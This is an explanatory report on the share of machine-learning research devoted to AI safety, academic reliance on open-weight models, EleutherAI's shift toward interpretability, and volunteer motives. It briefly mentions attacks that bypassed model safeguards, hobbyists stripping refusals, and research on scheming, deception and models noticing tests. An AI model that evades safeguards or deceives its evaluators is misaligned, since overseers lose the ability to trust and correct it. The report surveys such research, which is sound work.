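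Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for keywords and had a language model check the matches. They classified 2,874 as purely about safety.

| Source | Papers counted | Definition of safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Two conferences, 2026 | Narrow | 8.3% |
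| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences, 2025 | Narrow | 6.4% |
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | Broad, without ethics | 2.8% |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from six universities, 2020–2025 | Broad, with ethics and privacy | 12% |
| ETO | All AI research in English, 2018–2023 | Very broad | about 2% |

Silva and Oduro's data show how a few choices can change the answer:

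1. Start with 2025 and count papers in which safety is a main goal. The share is 6.4%.
2. Add the years from 2020 to 2024, when safety papers were rarer. The share falls to 3.1% (2,182 of 69,290).
3. Put back the papers that the second model removed. The share rises to 4.6% (3,172 papers).
4. Add ethics papers on the same terms. The share rises to 12.1% (8,374 papers).
5. Replace the conference papers with all AI research in English, as ETO does. The share falls to 2–3%, even with a very broad definition.

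The last step has a large effect because most AI research never appears at these conferences. ETO finds about 25 times as many safety articles as Silva and Oduro, but its total for all AI research also includes work such as software that reads medical scans. The share also varies by country. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that safety made up 5% of American authors' AI papers from 2017 to 2021, at a time when ETO put the worldwide figure at 2%.

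Strauss and colleagues get a high share partly because they select papers that mention terms such as "language model" or "GPT". Much recent safety research concerns language models, so this filter probably removes a larger share of other papers than of safety papers. Their definition of safety research also covers bias, privacy, policy and performance benchmarks. ETO's *How we define AI safety* is stricter about general improvements and would probably exclude a method that only makes AI systems more accurate.

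Studies with similar totals can also disagree widely about which papers count as safety research. Roytburg and Miller's 2.8% is close to the 3.1% that Silva and Oduro found for the same years. But when Silva and Oduro compared the two sets of labels, only 27% of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety met the narrow definition. Another 31% were about reliability, and 32% were general machine learning.

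Silva and Oduro used the narrow definition because AI companies' safety policies rely on it, but they argue that it leaves out serious harms. For example, a paper on racial bias in a chatbot usually counts as ethics rather than safety. None of the 2,182 safety abstracts named Black or African-diaspora communities. The 12.1% figure is therefore more useful than the 4.6% figure for readers who regard discrimination as a safety problem.

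### What safety papers study

Both of the narrow counts sort safety papers by kind, and interpretability is the largest group in each.

| Kind of work | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 | *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 (35%) | 657 (28%) |
| Red teaming | 422 (19%) | 286 (12%) |
| Alignment training (training models to behave as intended) | 398 (18%) | 457 (20%) |
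| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to mislead a model) | 127 (6%) | 298 (13%) |
| Safeguards | 124 (6%) | 199 (9%) |
| Evaluation and auditing | 115 (5%) | 55 (2%) |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people struggle to check) | 113 (5%) | 164 (7%) |

The evaluation figures are probably too low. Silva and Oduro left out the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where many evaluation papers appear, and the LessWrong figure covers only tests for dangerous capabilities. Each paper also gets only one main label, so a new test for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) may count as red teaming rather than evaluation.

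In Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers, the share on interpretability or monitoring fell from 56% in 2020 to 33% in 2025, although the number of such papers rose from about 19 to about 417. Work on attacking, testing or constraining models grew faster, rising from 18% to 60% of the total.

Silva and Oduro count interpretability research as safety research if it gives general insight into how models work, even when it studies a toy model. Some of the researchers doing this work may be more interested in how models reason than in preventing harm. Without the 761 interpretability papers, safety's share for 2020–2025 would fall from 3.1% to 2.1%.

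Some of the problems that most worry safety advocates get little attention at conferences. Silva and Oduro found 28 papers on four of them: controlling untrusted AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, and biological risks. The LessWrong data contain 101, only 4% of safety papers. Much of the work on these problems appears in reports and blog posts, so the small share of papers doesn't show that researchers neglect them.

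Earlier researchers used "safety" for quite different work. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers found in searches up to November 2023. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data. Silva and Oduro would class much of that work as reliability, which is one reason robustness looks so small in the newer counts.

### Why academics need open-weight models

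Interpretability and alignment training make up 53% of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted, and both usually require access to a model's weights. Most academics therefore rely on models that companies release, as hobbyists do.

Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, examined this dependence for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They chose eight families of open-weight models, including Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-2, and reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers that mentioned each one. They found 258 papers that needed the weights, including 16 duplicates, and recorded what the researchers did with them:

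| Use | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% |
| Examining a model's internals | 27% |
| Compression, such as quantization | 27% |
| Other modifications | 16% |
| Further general training | 8% |
| Combining models | 8% |
| Testing hardware | 1% |

A paper can have several uses, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Nearly 90% of the papers had an academic author and about half had a company author.

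For comparison, Miller and colleagues reviewed highly cited papers that used the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 3. The research in these papers consisted almost entirely of prompting the models and studying their answers. OpenAI let customers fine-tune some of its closed models, but they could upload only 512 megabytes of data and couldn't see how the model changed internally.

Some of the safety research in the CSET sample would have been impossible with that kind of access. Researchers in Singapore identified layers in Llama 2 and Mistral that were important for safety, then edited them to make the models more resistant to jailbreaks. Another team used a model's internal calculations to design images that controlled its output more than 80% of the time, and one of their attacks bypassed the model's safeguards.

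Academics use open weights for much the same purposes as hobbyists. Many of the fine-tuning papers taught models chemistry, medicine or Chinese, and papers on compressing models were as common as papers on examining their internals. Sometimes one project served both safety and capability. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Virginia found a simpler way to align models with human preferences, and claimed it produced the strongest model of its size at the time.

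These percentages don't show how academics divide their time. Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted an open-weight model, which would include many safety evaluations. They also recorded what researchers did rather than why. Researchers might fine-tune a model as part of an experiment on deception, for instance, or examine its internals to help make it faster.

### Do other researchers check the results?

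Anyone with an open model's weights can try to repeat an experiment on it, whereas companies often withdraw the closed models that earlier papers used. But there is little evidence on how often researchers check each other's safety claims.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten papers. Four were about training models with human feedback, three about red teaming and safety evaluation, two about interpretability and one about robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside red-team study of its main claim.

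With only ten papers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 27.8%. Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common in the field. That is plausible, but the interval accounts only for chance in choosing the papers. Navaie coded all ten alone, and a second reader might have coded them differently. A full study of at least 30 papers, with two coders, is under way.

The test also likely misses some replications, because a paper can't cite those done after it was published. The pilot included no capability papers for comparison. Navaie notes that independent replication is uncommon in mainstream AI research too, so safety research may be no worse.

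The same ten papers did better on admitting uncertainty. Nine discussed their limitations in some detail, and four reported worst-case results or tests against deliberate attacks. Only one met the pilot's standard for transparency. A fairer test of verification would follow each paper for several years and look for attempts to repeat its main experiment.

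## How did EleutherAI move from building models to studying them?

EleutherAI, the group behind the Evaluation Harness and Delphi, is the best-documented case of a volunteer AI community changing what it works on. It formed in 2020 to copy a company's language model. By early 2023 it had full-time researchers and a stated focus on interpretability and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Most of the evidence comes from EleutherAI's own members, so it is more reliable about what they did than why they did it.

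### From a joke to a 20-billion-parameter model

In July 2020, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao set up a Discord server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, which only selected users could try. The idea began as a joke on someone else's server. Leahy had free access to Google's AI chips through a research programme, but EleutherAI (2021) says the members didn't expect to get very far. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), a paper about how the group works, describes the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from fields other than machine learning.

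They first assembled the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text, because OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data. Then they trained a series of models:

| Model | Released | Parameters (largest version) | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 2.7 billion | 1.5% |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | 3% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | 11% |
| Pythia | December 2022 | 13 billion | 7% |

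EleutherAI's members saw GPT-Neo as practice and left the finished models in storage for months before releasing them. By July, people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times. GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest public English language model when it came out. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, lent the hardware in return for public thanks, a promise to publish the model and an attempt at a smaller version. The training run crashed more than once because the volunteers forgot to clear space for saved copies of the model.

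EleutherAI never built a model of GPT-3's size. Pythia was smaller than GPT-NeoX-20B because its purpose was to help researchers study how models learn.

### How alignment became a priority

EleutherAI's accounts differ on how much safety mattered at the start. In July 2021, the group wrote that safety research had always been a primary motivation. *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther*, written after the founders had left, says that many core members thought alignment was important but that it was not the group's main focus. Members mostly discussed it in one channel while working on other things. Both accounts could be true if the founders saw large models as a means to safety research. But in its first year, the group published far more on models and data than on alignment.

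The single channel later became many. One reading group worked through an introductory alignment course adapted from Richard Ngo's, and another invited researchers to present their interpretability papers. These discussions changed at least some people's interests. Shivanshu Purohit, an engineer who later helped run the non-profit, said the server had led him to focus on AI safety for the first time.

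In spring 2022, so many leaders left that members wondered whether EleutherAI was over. Leahy and Black co-founded Conjecture, an alignment company in London, and Gao joined OpenAI to work on alignment. But others left to build models and tools. EleutherAI reports that Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, hired most of its members who had worked with image generators. Ben Wang, who had worked on GPT-J, went to OpenAI to research language models. Louis Castricato started CarperAI to make open tools for training models on human feedback.

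These departures made alignment research harder for EleutherAI, because many of the people who knew most about it had left. Interpretability was the main exception. Stella Biderman, who became the group's director, spent the summer planning a revival. She believed people came to the server to be near active research, so she opened a public channel for Pythia and persuaded two other researchers to run projects there. She also helped core contributors find money to work on EleutherAI part-time. By early 2023, nearly a dozen people were writing interpretability papers.

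Pythia contains models of several sizes, with copies saved at many points during training and a record of the order of the training data. Researchers can therefore look for the point when a model memorises a passage, then check whether a larger model does so earlier. Within a week of the release, two papers had cited Pythia and a dozen people had written to say they were excited about it. EleutherAI had also offered partly trained copies of GPT-NeoX-20B to anyone who asked, but reported no serious requests. That model was too large for many researchers to run, and they had to ask for the copies, so the difference in response doesn't prove that interest in studying training had grown.

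In early 2023, EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute. It announced that over twenty regular contributors were doing research full-time, and that it would start more alignment and interpretability projects.

### How a project starts, and how it can stall

EleutherAI had no formal membership in its volunteer years, and nobody assigned work. Phang and colleagues describe how a typical project developed:

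1. A member has an idea, often after reading a new paper, and tries some first experiments alone.
2. If the idea looks promising, the member recruits volunteers on the server.
3. Once the plan is clear, the team asks to use EleutherAI's shared computing and may open a channel for the project.
4. The team works in public, so anyone who wanders into the channel can suggest a fix or join in.
5. EleutherAI announces the finished work to the whole server.

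This let newcomers get into research unusually quickly. Phang and colleagues recall that some people with little background in computer science became core contributors, or even led projects, within weeks.

Volunteers often lost interest, or delivered work late or not at all. In early 2022, Biderman and two others started work on the Tuned Lens, a method for reading a model's provisional predictions partway through its computation. One of them then founded a company, the others were busy, and the project stalled until Nora Belrose, a newcomer, took it over.

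Working in public also let others publish members' ideas first without crediting them. Members sometimes cited their own tweets to show that they had found something earlier. Phang and colleagues decided that the benefits of openness outweighed this drawback.

Dual-use findings, which could help people cause harm as well as prevent it, were harder to handle. EleutherAI could review a model before releasing it, but it couldn't review every conversation on a public server, so it relied on members' judgement. In the discussion under Conjecture's launch announcement, Leahy said that EleutherAI had handled risky findings well for such an open group but that there were obvious limits. Openness had helped draw people into alignment, but it didn't suit all the work some of them then wanted to do, and Conjecture kept its research private by default.

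### Why did the group change direction?

EleutherAI says it changed direction because other people had begun to release large models. It had trained its own because researchers had no other way to get them. By the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B was tied for sixth-largest public language model, and the largest was the size of GPT-3. This explains why the group stopped trying to build the largest public model, but not why it chose interpretability over something like making better chatbots. The timing doesn't fit the explanation perfectly either. Biderman had been working on Pythia for close to a year by early 2023, so she probably started within a few months of GPT-NeoX-20B's release.

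The leaders' existing interest in alignment explains the choice of subject better. At the start of 2021, before the group had released any model, Leahy spoke of doing "our own brand of safety-focused research" in VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 033*, from June 2021, he listed alignment among the group's main interests. These statements are useful evidence because they came long before the change, although he had a reason to stress safety when people were questioning the release of large models. But the leaders' interest can't explain the timing, since they had held it for two years while the group mostly built models. All three founders had moved on by the time the group turned to interpretability.

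Pay made research easier to finish. Leahy and Biderman separately concluded that a volunteer group couldn't keep its best people or get them to do boring work. Biderman told The NonProfit Times that an institute could employ people full-time and plan longer projects. But not all paid work was safety work, since Stability AI was paying former members to build image generators. Money from safety funders doesn't seem to have started the move to studying models either. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* lists the non-profit's funders as Stability AI, Hugging Face, CoreWeave, Lambda, Canva and the former head of GitHub. Open Philanthropy later recommended $2.6 million over four years for Belrose's interpretability research, which she had already begun at EleutherAI.

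Interpretability also suited people with little money. EleutherAI thought it was especially easy for machine-learning researchers to take up, and Pythia's smallest model, with 19 million parameters, could run on almost any computer. This probably helped the group recruit. In EleutherAI's *Community Spotlight*, one volunteer describes joining after seeing a tweet about Pythia. But a small budget is unlikely to have been the main cause of the shift, because EleutherAI had to train the whole suite before anyone could study it cheaply. EleutherAI also argued that its advantage was in studying larger models.

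The shift probably had all of these causes: members already wanted to study models, other groups' releases freed them from having to build the largest ones, and being paid helped them finish projects. Because all of this happened within about a year, EleutherAI's history alone can't show how much each cause mattered.

### BigScience and LAION

Two other open communities were active at about the same time. BigScience made the language model BLOOM, and LAION, a German non-profit, made huge datasets of captioned images. Phang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that neither put much emphasis on alignment or existential risk.

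BigScience and LAION both did some safety work in a broader sense. BigScience released its models under a licence designed with potential harms in mind, and LAION published a detector for explicit images. The contrast with EleutherAI is smaller if safety includes content filters. Phang and colleagues also describe these rival groups from EleutherAI's point of view, and their account stops before EleutherAI's non-profit was founded.

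Even so, the comparison suggests that the leaders' interests mattered. BigScience and LAION could also see that companies and other groups were releasing more models, and LAION was already a non-profit. Neither seems to have been enough to turn a community towards alignment. But the groups also differed in other ways. BigScience was a workshop built around a shared model, so its participants could return to their usual jobs afterwards. LAION's datasets were still useful when other groups released larger language models, so it had less reason to look for a new purpose.

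EleutherAI was also more open than BigScience, which worked in an invitation-only chat group, and LAION, which did much of its research on a private server. Someone who joined EleutherAI to build a language model could easily come across an alignment discussion.

The groups also shared people. Through BigScience, Biderman met Hailey Schoelkopf, who then did much of the work on Pythia, and Colin Raffel, who joined EleutherAI's board. BigScience trained or introduced some of the people who helped EleutherAI turn to interpretability, though it did not make that turn itself.

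### Did releasing the models help safety?

Critics object that EleutherAI spread powerful technology first and studied its risks later. Belrose acknowledges that many people who care about alignment fear open models will speed up AI progress or help people with bad intentions, but she disagrees.

EleutherAI's *Why release a large language model* gives three main arguments in reply:

- Safety researchers need access to a model's weights to study how it works, and some abilities appear only in large models. GPT-3 had already existed for some time without causing a catastrophe, so researchers could study models of that size before more dangerous ones arrived.
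- OpenAI did more than 99% of the damage when it published the GPT-3 paper, because the paper showed that anyone with enough money could build such a model.
- Withholding models would not protect society from disinformation, since people already had other ways to spread it. Researchers needed to study the attacks and develop defences.

EleutherAI also set a limit. It would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, because nobody could know what it might do.

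The first argument has held up well. Much academic safety research now depends on open weights. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a US Senate forum, Biderman said that hundreds of researchers had used the group's models, but she didn't say how many were studying safety.

The second argument is weaker. EleutherAI gives no data for the 99% figure, and the argument mainly concerns governments and companies that could afford to train their own models. A public release makes more difference to people without that money. EleutherAI replied that the most dangerous 1% of actors would do nearly all the damage and would get the technology anyway. But much of the documented harm from later open-weight models, such as sexual images of real people, has come from users who only had to adapt a model someone else had trained.

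People also wanted the models for reasons unrelated to safety. NovelAI, a commercial storytelling service, built its product on them. When EleutherAI left the GPT-NeoX-20B training run visible without announcing it, the first person known to notice was an anonymous 4chan user. Nobody has measured how much the models helped safety research compared with other uses, so their overall effect is uncertain. The case for releasing them became stronger once EleutherAI itself began doing more of the research it had given as a reason for building them.

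### EleutherAI in 2026

EleutherAI still builds models and datasets. It has released models for mathematics, Korean language models and, in 2025, the Common Pile, an 8-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. It now divides its work into open-source AI, the science of how models learn, and safety, so it has broadened its focus more than it has switched from building models to studying them.

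Some of EleutherAI's safety work deals with people removing safeguards from open-weight models. *Deep Ignorance* argues that training a model to refuse, or filtering what users type, only suppresses dangerous knowledge. The project instead removes dangerous material from the training data, so that someone who strips out the refusals will find less to recover. The group also studies deception, sycophancy and whether models can tell that someone is testing them. It runs a programme with the safety organisation FAR.AI on making open-weight models safer during initial training.

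EleutherAI has fewer staff now than the twenty or more contributors who worked full-time in 2023, though other organisations may have paid some of them. The server is also less of a training ground than it was, since EleutherAI now asks people who want to learn about AI research to mainly observe.

Beginners can instead apply to the Summer of Open AI Research, a mentored online programme that EleutherAI first ran in 2025, with no budget. EleutherAI expected about 100 applications and received more than 500. It accepted 142 people, of whom 99 (70%) were still active at the end.

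EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research* (2026) lists the number of places and weekly hours for most of the second year's projects. The table uses these figures to estimate how volunteers' time would be divided if every place were full. It takes the middle of each range of hours, or the minimum where the programme gives only a minimum.

| Kind of project | Projects | Places | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
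| Safety, and interpretability of language models | 8 | 37 | 520 |
| Interpretability linked to astronomy or drug research | 4 | 13 | 235 |
| Applications, such as synthetic singing and drone video | 4 | 21 | 175, plus one project with no stated hours |

The programme lists 12 of its 16 projects under interpretability or safety. Judged by purpose, only about half of the 16 seem to be safety research, and they account for about half of the places and hours. Those eight projects could take up to about 2,600 hours over the five weeks, somewhat more than one person works full-time in a year. These figures describe what was planned, not what people did.

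Papers from the programme have so far been less focused on safety. Of the seven that EleutherAI lists from the two years, one is about a safeguard against false statements and another is about a way to stop models learning bad behaviour during fine-tuning. The rest are about music, audio, images and astronomy. But several interpretability projects planned to publish blog posts instead of papers. EleutherAI's *Research Notes* includes a post by three participants. They tested whether Anthropic's method for translating a model's activations into English gives stable explanations when they reword the text or repeat the training from a different random start.

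## Why do volunteers prefer some kinds of work to others?

EleutherAI's volunteers chose their own projects, as most open-source contributors do. Surveys of open-source programmers find that they mainly choose work that they need, learn from or enjoy. Tinkering with a model to make it more capable often offers all three. Interpretability research can be just as enjoyable, but it usually takes longer to get started, and more of the benefit goes to other people.

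### What contributors say they want

Between 2000 and 2002, three surveys asked open-source programmers about their motives. Hars and Ou had 81 respondents, Lakhani and Wolf had 684, and Ghosh and colleagues had 2,784. Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues asked 242 contributors many of the same questions in 2020 for *The Shifting Sands of Motivation* (2021). Learning ranked first or second among motives in all four surveys, and 93% of the 2020 respondents agreed that it was one of their reasons for contributing.

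Lakhani and Wolf's respondents ranked needing the software for work third and reputation tenth. On the same list of motives in 2020, needing the software fell to seventh and reputation rose to fifth. Motives also change as people keep contributing. In the 2020 survey, 29% said they had started because they needed the software, but only 22% gave that as a reason for continuing. The share citing fun rose from 9% to 19%.

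A larger survey, run by the Linux Foundation and Harvard in the same year, produced a different ranking of motives. Nagle, Wheeler and colleagues (2020) asked contributors to rank ten motives for working on their main project, and just over 500 did. The table compares their answers with the closest items in the other survey.

| Motive | Nagle and colleagues: people who put it in their top three | Gerosa and colleagues: place among 21 items |
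|---|---|---|
| Needing a feature, or the software itself | 278 | 12th |
| Learning | 276 | 1st |
| Creative or stimulating work | 222 | 2nd |
| Obligation, as a user of free software | 205 | 14th |
| Belief in open source | 184 | 6th |
| Helping others | 154 | 9th |
| Being paid | 99 | 20th |
| Working with the team | 89 | 6th |
| Career | 83 | 11th |
| Recognition | 38 | 10th |

The surveys agree that volunteers are motivated by learning and stimulating work, but disagree sharply on how much they are motivated by needing the software themselves. The wording of the questions may explain some of this difference, because needing one particular fix is more common than needing a whole program. About half of the people in the larger survey were also paid for some of their open-source work. Nagle and colleagues note that they can't tell whether someone needed a feature for a hobby or for a job.

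The low rankings of pay and career are also hard to interpret. About three-quarters of the people in the larger survey already had full-time jobs, and 55% thought open-source work had helped their pay or job prospects. People may also be reluctant to admit that they want recognition. Economists have given career motives more weight. In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), Lerner and Tirole argue that programmers contribute partly to show their skill to employers, and that this incentive is stronger when more of the people they want to impress can see the work.

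There seems to be no comparable survey of people who work on open AI models. The closest study, *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), reports interviews with 17 developers from 14 language-model projects. The developers mentioned recognition, careers, personal passion and open science as motives, much as programmers do. They worked on organised projects at places such as Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, so their answers are a poor guide to hobbyists who fine-tune models alone. Some hobbyists have a financial motive. Lee and colleagues report that many members of r/LocalLLaMA sell fine-tuned models or private installations to businesses.

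The motive that most clearly favours tinkering is wanting a better model for one's own use. A novelist who fine-tunes a model on fiction gets a better writing assistant, but would gain mainly knowledge from finding out how the model represents villains. Ideology can lead people to either kind of work. Many contributors to SAELens want to protect humanity from AI, but some hobbyists remove models' refusals because they object to companies deciding what is acceptable. Learning and enjoyment don't clearly favour either kind.

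### What the 2020 survey found about security

The Linux Foundation and Harvard surveyed open-source contributors to find ways to make the software more secure. They emailed contributors to the most widely used projects and also invited all other contributors. They received 1,866 responses and analysed the 1,196 from people who had given their location and answered at least one question about their contributions. Only 603 people finished the survey, which had 81 questions on subjects such as motives, pay, training and security practices. About 91% of the respondents were men, and most lived in Europe or North America.

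One question asked people to divide their open-source time between eight tasks:

- writing new code
- improving existing features
- maintaining the project
- organising and administration
- reporting or documenting bugs
- suggesting new features
- writing documentation
- responding to security issues

On average, respondents spent 2.27% of their contribution time responding to security issues, and in their ideal division of time they would spend only 0.06 percentage points more. Someone who contributes ten hours a week would therefore spend about 14 minutes on security issues and want to spend about 22 seconds more.

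The exact figures are doubtful. *FOSS Security, and Transparency at the Linux Foundation* (2021), a post on Philippe Cloutier's blog, describes a failed attempt to reproduce them from the survey data. The Linux Foundation had not answered a question about them after three weeks. The translators of the report's Japanese edition note that the appendix gives 2.83% and 0.43 points instead. On those figures, the same person would spend 17 minutes a week on security issues and want about two and a half minutes more, which is still very little.

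A more serious problem is that the question covered only part of security work. Respondents might count checking new code for weaknesses as maintenance, or rewriting a risky component as improving a feature. The Linux Foundation (2020) nevertheless announced the 2.27% as time spent "on security", and BetaNews repeated this in its headline, *Open source developers spend less than three percent of their time on security*.

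Other answers show that some projects do more than respond to problems. *Top Security Takeaways from the 2020 FOSS Contributor Survey* (Miller, 2021) reports that 41% had a maintainer or core developer who focused on security, 26% had a security policy and 22% used threat models (structured lists of possible attacks). But respondents left these questions blank for about two-thirds of their projects, so the true shares could be quite different.

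The survey gives weaker evidence about people's reasons. Its best-known part is the remarks of just two contributors, whom Nagle and colleagues quote. One called security "a soul-withering chore", and the other found it "an insufferably boring procedural hindrance". Both were answering a question about where they get security advice, not why they spend so little time on it.

People wanted to spend less time on maintenance, bug reports and administration, and more on new code and ideas for features. Lack of training may also matter, since 86% had formal training in software development but only 40% had any in secure development.

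Many contributors wanted outside help. When the researchers asked what kind would be most useful, 66% chose fixes for bugs and security problems, 52% chose new features and 34% chose free security audits. *Maintainer Perspectives on Open Source Software Security* (2023), a later Linux Foundation survey, found that maintainers' two favourite ways to improve security were more intelligent tools and automation that reduces developers' fatigue. Nagle and colleagues concluded that projects should try to improve security without asking volunteers for much more time, and that interviews would be needed to learn why volunteers avoid security work.

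### Is AI safety research like software security?

Both kinds of work aim to prevent harm, so it can be hard to see when they have succeeded. They also require skills that many programmers lack, and they take time away from building something new.

The routine parts of safety research are the most similar to reviewing code for security flaws. A volunteer might spend days adapting a benchmark until its scores match the published ones, or test dozens of quantized models for weakened refusals. Someone who dislikes security review would probably dislike these tasks too.

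Interpretability is less similar to security work. People who respond to a security issue have to deal, often urgently, with a problem someone else has found. An interpretability volunteer can choose a question that seems interesting and learn how a model works while trying to answer it. This offers learning and intellectual stimulation, which came first and second in the survey by Gerosa and colleagues.

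Many people seem to enjoy interpretability, judging by the response to Neuronpedia's game and the number of papers on the subject. But the game also had leaderboards, which may have motivated players, and researchers may have chosen the subject for their careers. No survey has compared how much people enjoy interpretability, evaluation and fine-tuning.

Security work can be interesting. Some respondents to the 2020 survey had learned about security from hacking challenges and "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into systems to find hidden pieces of text. Red teaming probably has a similar appeal, because the tester tries to outwit a model.

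Volunteers' preference for enjoyable work may therefore affect which kinds of safety research they do as much as how much they do. They would look for new features or new jailbreaks, and leave too little time for repeating experiments, maintaining software and fixing the faults they find. This fits the experience of EleutherAI's leaders, who found it hard to get volunteers to do boring work. Tinkering with capabilities also includes boring work, but some of it, such as model conversion, is easy to automate.

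### Safety work as a public good

A published safety test is what economists call a public good, something that many people can use at once and that nobody can easily be stopped from using. People can benefit from the test without helping to write it, so each of them has a reason to wait for someone else to write it.

Suppose a test would take 40 hours to write and would save each of a model's 1,000 users one hour of checking. Together, the users would save 1,000 hours, or 25 times as long as the test took to write. But a user who wrote it would spend 40 hours to save one. If everyone considered only their own time, nobody would write it.

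Linåker and colleagues describe a milder version of this at EleutherAI. People often suggest projects that they think EleutherAI should do. When the staff have no time for one, they ask the person who suggested it to lead it.

Fine-tuned models and safety tests are both public goods once someone shares them, but the maker of a model usually has more use for it than the writer of a safety test has for the test. A hobbyist who wants a model for role-play may think it worth 40 hours of work even if nobody else ever downloads it, and sharing it then takes almost no extra effort.

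Some of the people who benefit from safety research never use the model. For example, a filter that prevents an image generator from making sexual pictures of real people mainly helps the people who would have been in the pictures. They may never hear of the filter, in which case they can't thank its maker or offer to help.

Not all safety work has to lose out in this way, because the maker can gain things other than the product. In simple terms, a volunteer will do a project if

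own use + enjoyment + learning + reputation and career > cost in time and money

whereas the project is worth doing for everyone if the total benefit exceeds the cost. In the example, someone who valued the enjoyment and experience of writing the test at 45 hours would write it, and the other 999 users would get it free. People who care about strangers may also count some of the strangers' benefit as their own.

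The public-good argument predicts that volunteers will do too little safety work, but it can't show the size of the shortfall. The 2020 survey is consistent with this prediction, since contributors wanted audits and outside fixes more than they wanted to spend time on security. However, the survey didn't measure how much security work would be worth doing, and its figure for outside fixes includes ordinary bugs as well as security problems.

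Volunteers may contribute more when each contribution takes little effort. Linåker and colleagues report that the community around Bielik, a family of Polish language models, gave over 60,000 responses to surveys that assess toxic text. Answering them is useful safety work that needs little preparation, although the researchers don't say how many people took part or how long each response took.

### The cost of getting started

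Many kinds of safety research need much more preparation than improving models does. A newcomer to interpretability has to learn the main ideas, install unfamiliar software and collect or find data on a model's activations. This can put off someone who would otherwise prefer the work.

Suppose a volunteer has 20 hours to spare. Tinkering gives them 5 units of value an hour, which can include enjoyment, learning or usefulness. Interpretability gives them 7 units an hour, but only after 10 hours of setup. Over the 20 hours, they would get 100 units from tinkering (20 × 5) and 70 from interpretability (10 × 7).

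| Choice | Setup hours | Hours left | Value per hour | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkering | 0 | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Interpretability, slow setup | 10 | 10 | 7 | 70 |
| Interpretability, fast setup | 2 | 18 | 7 | 126 |

With a 10-hour setup, the volunteer does better by tinkering, even though they find interpretability more rewarding. Cutting the setup to 2 hours makes interpretability the better choice. The two options are equal when setup takes about 5.7 hours, because 7 × (20 − 5.7) is about 100.

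People who expect to stay longer have less reason to mind a slow setup. With the 10-hour setup, interpretability overtakes tinkering after 35 hours, since 7 × (35 − 10) and 5 × 35 both equal 175. With the 2-hour setup, it does so after 7 hours. The typical contributor in the survey by Gerosa and colleagues spent 5 hours a week on open source. At that pace, interpretability would take seven weeks to overtake tinkering with the longer setup and less than a week and a half with the shorter one.

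Seven weeks is a long time for a casual volunteer. Nagle and colleagues found that many occasional contributors spent less than 4 hours a week, and that lack of time was the most common reason for stopping. A slow setup may therefore mostly exclude people with jobs and families, while students and funded researchers can more easily wait for the benefit.

Easier setup won't change everyone's choice. If the volunteer got only 4 units an hour from interpretability, 20 hours would give them 80 units even with no setup, so they would still tinker. If better fine-tuning tools raised the value of tinkering to 7 units an hour, it would give 140 units, and the volunteer would again choose it. Tools that make setup easier are most likely to shift effort when people already want to do safety research and setup is what stops them.

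### Feedback, download counts and home hardware

Tinkerers also find out sooner whether their work succeeded. Someone who has quantized a chatbot can talk to it within minutes, and someone who has trained an image adapter can look at the pictures. An interpretability volunteer may test an idea for weeks and learn only that it was wrong. In the example with the fast setup, if half of the interpretability projects gave the volunteer nothing of value, the expected total would fall from 126 units to 63, below the 100 from tinkering. A negative result can still be valuable, but mostly to other researchers.

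Work that produces quick results suits the way people use model hubs. Linåker and colleagues describe earlier research that found "nomadic" communities on Hugging Face, where people gather around a new model and soon move on to a newer one. A fine-tune can be ready while a model is still popular, but a careful study of the same model may appear after most of its users have left, unless researchers have agreed to keep studying it, as many have with GPT-2.

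Volunteers get more public credit for some kinds of work than for others. Hugging Face shows downloads and likes on each model's page, and its former leaderboard gave hobbyists a rank to improve. The maker of a popular chatbot can show these numbers to friends or employers. Someone who reports a fault in that chatbot may help just as many people, but the report doesn't add to their own downloads. Interpretability researchers can earn recognition through papers and citations instead, though these probably matter more to academics than to hobbyists.

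It is unclear how strongly the counts influence people. Recognition came last in the top-three rankings that Nagle and colleagues collected, but those came from programmers, not people who upload models. A hub could test the effect by hiding the counts from a random group of contributors and recording what they publish next, but no one appears to have done this.

Home hardware gives people another reason to tinker with models. Someone who already owns a graphics card for running chatbots can fine-tune small ones for little more than the cost of electricity. Because the card's memory is limited, its owner also has a practical reason to quantize larger models so that they fit. The same card can run many interpretability experiments on small models, but an afternoon spent quantizing a larger one gives the owner a better chatbot to use that evening.

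## Do better tools and easier access shift what people work on?

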